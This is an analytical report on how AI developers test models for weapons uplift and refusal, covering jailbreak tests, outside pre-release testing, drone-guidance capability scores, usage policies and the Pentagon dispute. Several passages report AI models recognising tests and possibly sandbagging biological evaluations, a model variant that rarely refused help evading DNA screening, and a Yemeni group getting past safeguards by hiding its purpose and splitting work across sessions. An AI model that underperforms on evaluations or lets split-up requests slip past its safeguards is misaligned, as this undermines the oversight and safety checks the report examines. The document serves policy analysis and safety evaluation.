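OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a refusal test that covers violence alongside biology and cyberattacks. The test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI instructed other AI models to write these prompts to break earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the model refuses to give unsafe help. OpenAI ran the test without the separate filters that protect the released product, so the score measures only the model's own behaviour.

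Astra refused at high rates across the set, and more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because the attacks were built to defeat earlier models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra's score on that half is better evidence that it can resist unfamiliar attacks.

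In a second, harder version of the test, the attacker can hold a conversation, study the model's answers and change tactics. OpenAI allows the attacker several attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that resisted 99 percent of attempts would resist 100 in a row only about 37 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures, but a high score on single attempts can still hide a weakness against a persistent attacker.

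A capability test on explosives would show how much the model could help the man who wants to bomb a railway station, beyond what he could find elsewhere. A refusal test shows whether the model would refuse to help him. As with xAI's limit on answers, a good refusal score doesn't establish how much the model knows.

### Weapons tests in OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight evaluations under the heading "Biological and Chemical":

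- ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench, which test whether a model can find faults in laboratory procedures
- the biorisk knowledge test
- a multiple-answer test of practical problems in virology
- a prediction task on the shells of AAV, a virus that scientists use in gene therapy
- a prediction task on the function of a protein called SHP2
- a screening task on how coronaviruses enter cells
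- a task on the joint evolution of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids, which are small rings of DNA

None of the eight names refers to a chemical weapon. Some of the questions may involve chemistry, but it is hard to tell from the list how much of the evidence for OpenAI's combined rating concerns nerve agents and other poisons. OpenAI does test the model's skill in medicinal chemistry, but it lists that test among the model's benefits. The model scored 49.6 percent, up from 28.9 percent for the previous version.

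The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 17, divides capability tests into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the categories for which OpenAI's voluntary policy sets thresholds. The biology and chemistry section has separate groups of tests for "high" and "critical" biological capabilities and a third group labeled informational. The capability section has no heading for radiological, nuclear or conventional weapons.

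The biology section is 16 pages long. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out three evaluations he had not seen before. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely it is that an experiment supports a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results that seven academics supplied, so the model could not have read the answers online. EUREKA-Bench asks a model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately. In the third, the company Sequitur Research had the model carry out part of a simulated laboratory workflow, using three harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

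OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol "high" for biological and chemical capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi wrote that scores fell slightly on the tests for the "high" level and improved slightly overall on the tests for "critical". He doubted that the models deserved the "critical" rating but wasn't confident that they didn't.

OpenAI's refusal tests cover far more subjects. Besides the jailbreaks, the GPT-6 Astra card describes several that involve violence or could do so:

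- **Difficult conversations.** OpenAI took examples from real use in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers.
- **Hidden intent.** These conversations concern self-harm and violent activities, and usually no single message reveals what the user wants. OpenAI also runs them with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.
- **Actions.** OpenAI checks what the model does with software tools as well as what it writes. One kind of harmful request is for help with planning a violent attack.
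- **Images.** The user combines text and a picture in a request that OpenAI's rules forbid.

OpenAI reported that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. The scores don't measure how often Astra gives a harmful answer in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard cases.

The hidden-intent test is the most relevant to the railway station bomber, who could split his plan into questions that look innocent on their own. But a prompt in the violence category could involve a bomb, a gun, a knife or no weapon at all, so a high score in that category doesn't show how a model handles requests about explosives.

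### Weapons tests in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, groups its scaling policy evaluations under chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

Anthropic made a similar comparison in July, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5). The method saves effort, since a model that is no more capable than one already assessed probably adds little risk. It only works for dangers that Anthropic assessed in the earlier model. If nobody tested Fable 5 on explosives, the comparison doesn't show how much either model could help a bomber.

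Anthropic also sells some models in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards against certain tasks in risky fields "such as biology and cybersecurity", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that only organisations that pass a verification programme, and some business customers, can use the Mythos version. Here too, Anthropic names the fields in which it has long tested its models.

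Anthropic's refusal testing is partly separate from the thresholds. In August 2025, Anthropic described adversarial testing for misuse that its usage policy forbids, such as fraud and inciting violence. It also described a Safeguards team that tests a range of subjects in that policy in depth. Requests for bomb-making help would belong to this kind of testing. The description didn't include results.

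### Outside tests of the same model with and without safeguards

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes capability and refusal tests on several variants of the same underlying model. One variant had no biological safeguards, which made it the best one for measuring what the model can do. Another kept its trained refusals but had no classifiers, the separate programs that check requests and answers. Others had the full safeguards of the public product.

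SecureBio found mixed changes in capability from earlier models, with no clear jump. Its most important finding came from a test that asks models for help evading the screening DNA manufacturers use to detect orders for dangerous sequences. An early variant without classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards always refused.

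SecureBio got access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and received updated versions on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The testing led to a change despite the tight schedule, but this depended on SecureBio having a test ready for that specific danger. A similar lapse in refusals about explosives could have gone unnoticed if neither OpenAI nor an outside tester had been checking for it.

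A developer's system card also describes a model at only one point in time. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts in three groups: the most dangerous topics, research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and biology that is harmless or close to the boundary. It scores models on both refusing hazardous prompts and answering benign ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the benchmark on models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. Refusal rates in system cards, for biology or any other subject, may therefore be out of date within weeks.

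### Cards from before and after SB 53

Anthropic's 2025 system cards have sections on CBRN, the same four weapon categories as the law, but those sections focus on biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, describes tests that included trials of whether the model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, virology tasks, and questions on getting past DNA screening. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give meaningful help, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. The August card for Claude Opus 4.1 lists only biological results in its CBRN section.

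OpenAI's categories are equally stable. In August 2025, it decided to treat the reasoning model in GPT-5 as "high" for biological and chemical capability, the same combined category it used for GPT-6.2. OpenAI was also running refusal tests before SB 53 took effect. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, came out three weeks earlier and had sections on forbidden content, jailbreaks and images.

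| Developer | Weapons in capability tests, 2025 | Weapons in capability tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical (GPT-5) | Biological and chemical (GPT-6.2) |
| Anthropic | Section titled CBRN, with biological tests (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | Chemical and biological (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Anthropic's change of heading matches a February 2026 change to its voluntary policy, which removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds. The old heading covered more than the tests did, so the new one may describe the same work more accurately.

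The statute's list does not appear to have determined what developers tested in the 2026 cards. SB 53 names radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI's capability section covers neither, and Anthropic's summary of its policy evaluations for Opus 4.8 mentions neither. OpenAI's new tests were in biology, covering scientific creativity and laboratory automation. This fits the explanation that developers test the dangers they consider most serious and already know how to measure.

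Lawmakers had already put CBRN weapons in bills by 2024, so a card from 2025 is not free of all legal influence, which limits the comparison. The Opus 4 card is still a good baseline because it came out four months before Newsom signed SB 53, when companies faced no penalty for testing for more.

### Could a developer test for explosives or drones?

The methods that developers use for biology have fairly clear counterparts for conventional weapons:

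| Method in use for biology | Counterpart for conventional weapons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, with refusals counted as correct | Questions that explosives or munitions engineers write and grade | The questions and answers are themselves sensitive |
| A trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't | Untrained people write a plan, which experts judge without anyone building anything | Much of the information is public, so people without the model may also do well |
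| A simulated task with a harmless stand-in | A model flies a simulated drone to a harmless object | Success in a simulation may not carry over to real conditions |

The trial would be the most useful test for explosives because it measures what the model adds. Suppose experts judge that 40 of 100 people with a search engine write a workable plan, and 45 of 100 people with the model do. The model would then add little, and a developer could reasonably leave explosives out of its framework. If the numbers were 5 and 45, the results would refute the argument that anyone can find bomb-making instructions online.

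For drones, the closest published test design is a simulated flight, which Meta suggested without giving results. The simulation would show whether a model can control a drone but not whether the model can tell a soldier from a civilian, which also matters for autonomous targeting.

A government laboratory can test whether a model helps with explosives better than a company can, because it has staff who work with explosives and rules for handling secret material. Governments may already run such tests on frontier models, and would have good reasons not to publish the numbers. Academic groups could run the trials on written plans, although a university ethics board might object to teaching participants about bombs. SecureBio and Sequitur Research ran outside tests on GPT-6.2 Astra that concerned biology.

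### Tests that never reach a card

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report tests of whether their models help with conventional bombs, so a company could run one before every release and never mention it. Anthropic, for example, discloses its policy testing but not the results. A company might also keep a result private because publishing it would tell attackers which model to use. If a system card doesn't include an explosives test, that is therefore good evidence that the developer didn't consider the result part of its public case for releasing the model, but weaker evidence that nobody ran one.

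Published scores can also be wrong, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and thezvi worried that such models might deliberately underperform on the biological evaluations. GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being noticed when OpenAI pushed it to, though OpenAI stressed that its evidence came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Counting refusals as correct answers doesn't solve this, because a model that underperforms on purpose gives a wrong answer instead of refusing.

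The results for OpenAI and Anthropic may not hold for the other developers. Google's threshold covers all four CBRN types, so its model reports are more likely to include radiological or nuclear tests. Google released three new Gemini 4 models in November 2026. Any results from Meta's drone scenario would probably appear in its preparedness reports. xAI's framework commits it to a benchmark with questions on both chemistry and biology.

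## Rules on explosives, arms and autonomous targeting outside the frameworks

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies both forbid customers to develop conventional weapons with their models, and both companies had such a rule before Newsom signed SB 53. Developers have dealt with autonomous weapons mostly in government contracts and statements of principle, and in early 2026 the subject caused an open dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

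Developers also test for more than their system cards show. In September 2026, Anthropic used a research post rather than a system card to publish results from tests of drone guidance and of finding people.

### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's models, including through another business's product. Users may not "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" or other systems for delivering lethal force. They also may not write weapons software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or put weapons on drones and vehicles. Anthropic bans explosive devices, including improvised ones, in the same clause as the four CBRN weapon types.

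One line in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", where the E stands for explosives. OpenAI also forbids customers to automate high-stakes national security decisions without human review. The railway station bomber would break both companies' rules by asking for instructions.

Meta's 2024 licence for its downloadable Llama models barred military use and weapon development, but that November the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. xAI put its promise about large-scale violence in its framework. Google's best-known rule on weapons was a pledge in its AI Principles, and the company dropped that pledge in 2025.

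| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI removes its general ban on "military and warfare" use but still forbids developing or using weapons |
| September 15, 2025 | Anthropic adds high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons by name to an existing ban on weapons and explosives |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October 29, 2025 | A new version of OpenAI's policy names conventional weapons and CBRNE |
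| November 12, 2026 | Anthropic's current rule takes effect and names targeting, fire control and arming drones |
| November 20, 2026 | OpenAI keeps its weapons wording and requires approval for national security uses |

Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI’s policy update signals for the future of AI and military* (2024) describes OpenAI's 2024 change, which opened the way to defence customers but kept the ban on weapons. A month after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) included the words "conventional weapons". OpenAI's changelog explains that revision as a move to one set of rules for all its products, rather than as a response to SB 53.

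Anthropic's earlier policy already forbade customers to produce, design or distribute weapons and explosives, according to *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* shows that the September 2025 version put "high-yield explosives" in the same clause as CBRN weapons. Anthropic's post summarising the new version, *Usage policy update* (2025), didn't mention weapons. Anthropic published its compliance framework only three months later, so it is unlikely to have left explosives out of the framework by oversight.

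The current version no longer uses the phrase "high-yield explosives" and is broader, covering explosive devices of any size. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the changes clarify existing rules and that the company drew on misuse it had seen, including in weapons development. Neither company is known to have narrowed its weapons rule since SB 53 took effect.

### Fully autonomous weapons and the Department of Defense

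Both companies can relax their rules for governments. Since at least June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has allowed contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The 2026 dispute was over two limits that Anthropic would not give up, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

According to ConductAtlas (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security on February 27, after the company refused to remove those limits. ConductAtlas expected the designation to bring restrictions or closer scrutiny for federal contracting officers.

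Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that Anthropic's position was that autonomous weapons need "proper oversight" and "guardrails" that don't currently exist. On the same day, the Department agreed terms with OpenAI that let it use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", within its own safety rules. Those terms suggest the Department thought the law and its own policy, rather than a supplier, should decide how much autonomy a weapon has.

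OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Department's newer name, sets out three "red lines". One is that nobody may use OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower, forbidding the Department to use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, that clause doesn't forbid the use. The contract also cites the Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires testing but doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright.

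Built In concluded that OpenAI's contract would permit an autonomous weapon that complied with US law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic's terms would not. It also suggested that OpenAI's phrase "human responsibility" could mean holding someone accountable after an attack, whereas "oversight" implies that a person is involved before or during it.

OpenAI answered this kind of objection by pointing to its other safeguards:

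- It provides its models only through the cloud and doesn't install them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one on board a drone.
- It runs its own filters and can update them.
- Its security-cleared staff stay involved.
- It says the contract holds the Department to today's laws and policies on autonomous weapons, even if they later change.

OpenAI was "confident" that together these measures made it impossible for the Department to power autonomous weapons with OpenAI's models. The company also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Department to offer every AI company the same terms. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had to take OpenAI's word for all of this.

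Cloud-only access is a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests. It prevents the model from running on a drone that has lost its connection. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and pass them to a weapon, or write guidance software that runs on the drone without the model. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and staff to detect either use.

OpenAI's national security principles are looser than its red line. They prohibit using its tools to decide on the use of force unless people exercise "appropriate human judgment" and remain accountable. In Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026), Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, attributes the phrase to the Pentagon and says a generation of analysts and service members would need training to keep applying that judgment. OpenAI incorporated the principles into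 its usage policies in October 2026, so they now apply to every approved national security customer.

In February 2025, before either of these disputes, Google removed from its AI Principles a pledge not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. Human rights groups criticised the decision. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but doesn't rule out any type of weapon. The change came nearly eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, which doesn't regulate sales to armed forces.

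### How a usage rule differs from a framework entry

A company's obligations on explosives depend partly on whether the rule is in a usage policy, which mainly binds customers, or in a framework, which binds the developer.

- **Thresholds.** Anthropic's ban on designing explosives applies equally to its weakest and strongest models. No level of ability triggers extra safeguards, as reaching a biological weapons threshold does.
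- **Testing.** A developer can forbid bomb-making without ever finding out whether its model is any good at it.
- **Results.** The ban may appear in a model's transparency report, but with no test result to go with it.
- **Compliance.** California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. In its usage policy, Anthropic says only that it "may" warn, limit or suspend a customer who breaks a rule, and SB 53 doesn't require it to do so.
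- **Changes.** A developer must publicly justify a material change to its framework, but it can rewrite a usage policy without giving reasons, or relax a rule for one customer in a contract that the public may never see.

Usage rules do have practical advantages. A developer can close an account immediately, whatever the scale of the planned harm, while a framework mostly governs decisions about releasing a model. A company may also defend a usage rule at considerable cost, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, even though SB 53 doesn't require it to.

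Anthropic's newest rules include requirements that come close to a safety standard for machines. These requirements apply when equipment acts on a model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, as when a drone flies where people may be present. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection, and something other than the model must enforce its operating limits. These requirements are much more specific than SB 53's undefined phrase "meaningful human oversight". But customers are responsible for meeting them, and they don't set conditions for armed drones, because the weapons rule forbids those altogether.

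### Anthropic's tests of drones and targeting

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) goes much further than the simulated drone flight that Meta suggested in its framework. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, asked models to write software that steers a small simulated drone into a vehicle. The drone started 300 to 450 metres away, and the software received the vehicle's position only in the first camera frame. Each trial had 12 launches, and after each one the model saw how the flight had gone and could revise its code.

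| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Hits on the same vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. None of the models consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys.

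In a second test, the software had to drop a small payload near a target. Opus 5 landed almost every drop within five metres of a stationary target, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade, but succeeded on only 28 percent of flights when the target weaved in gusting wind. In a third test, the software had to fly with jammed or falsified GPS signals. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 finished about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination.

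Anthropic also tested skills that intelligence analysts use to find people. Mythos Preview guessed the locations of 6,000 social media photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 kilometres, although they saw different images.

The drone results come entirely from simulation, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces testing real hardware. The tests didn't compare people with and without a model, so they don't measure uplift. Anthropic thinks the scores are more likely to understate the danger than overstate it, because the models worked without internet access or human help. The tests don't cover making explosives, or whether a model can tell a soldier from a civilian.

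Despite these limits, the scores are numerical and separate strong models from weak ones, so Anthropic could turn them into a capability threshold, such as a set hit rate against a moving vehicle. Anthropic says in the post that such abilities may affect how developers should train, safeguard and release models, and promises to keep monitoring them. The post doesn't set a threshold or mention Anthropic's compliance framework or its Responsible Scaling Policy.

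This fits the anchoring hypothesis better than anything in Anthropic's framework documents. The company took a conventional weapons risk seriously enough to measure it and publish the results, but is not known to have added it to the document that California can enforce. Other explanations are that Anthropic deliberately limits its voluntary policy to a few priorities, and that it published the post only in September, before the first yearly review of the compliance framework. SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from running the tests, since it published the results more than eight months after the law took effect.

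### Is a usage rule enough?

Developers' main published reason for leaving a weapon out of a framework is that AI adds little to what people can already do. Meta counts only harms that existing tools don't make possible, and OpenAI's voluntary policy also requires a risk to be new. This argument is reasonable for a simple bomb, and a would-be bomber's intentions probably matter more than which model he consults.

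Anthropic's experience with misuse also supports watching customers closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four cases of weapons development, people used Claude models to write or refine software for hardware they already had and understood. In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for help with price requests and tender documents that each looked ordinary on their own. A capability test wouldn't have caught him, because almost any model can draft a price request. Anthropic found the pattern by investigating the account's behavior over time.

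A threshold could also restrict too much. Camera drones and attack drones use similar stabilization software, so if a developer restricted every model that could write it, many ordinary engineers would lose a useful tool. Anthropic accepts that its filters for weapons requests will be imperfect for this reason.

The argument that the relevant knowledge is already public is much weaker for guided weapons. Anthropic says the expertise to write guidance software has historically been scarce and expensive, and in its tests strong models did a simplified version of the work in a few attempts. Materials and manufacturing still limit what a small group can build, but a group that already has rockets or drones and lacks only programmers could gain a lot from such models.

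A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude at once to write, research and review guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts under a usage rule, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

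Anthropic also added its filters for weapons development after it identified misuse. Testing its models for weapons development abilities before release might have shown earlier that the filters were needed, which is the purpose of a capability threshold. When OpenAI defended its Pentagon contract, it made the related criticism that other AI companies had relied on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that comparison, and its own ban on conventional weapons isn't backed by any published capability test either.

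Usage rules are weakest for models that people can download, because the developer has no account to close and can't see what users ask. Kimi K3 performed far worse than Anthropic's best models at hitting a vehicle, but it dropped its payload within five metres of a stationary target on 83 percent of flights. The developer's last chance to measure the danger of such a model and act on it is before publishing the weights.
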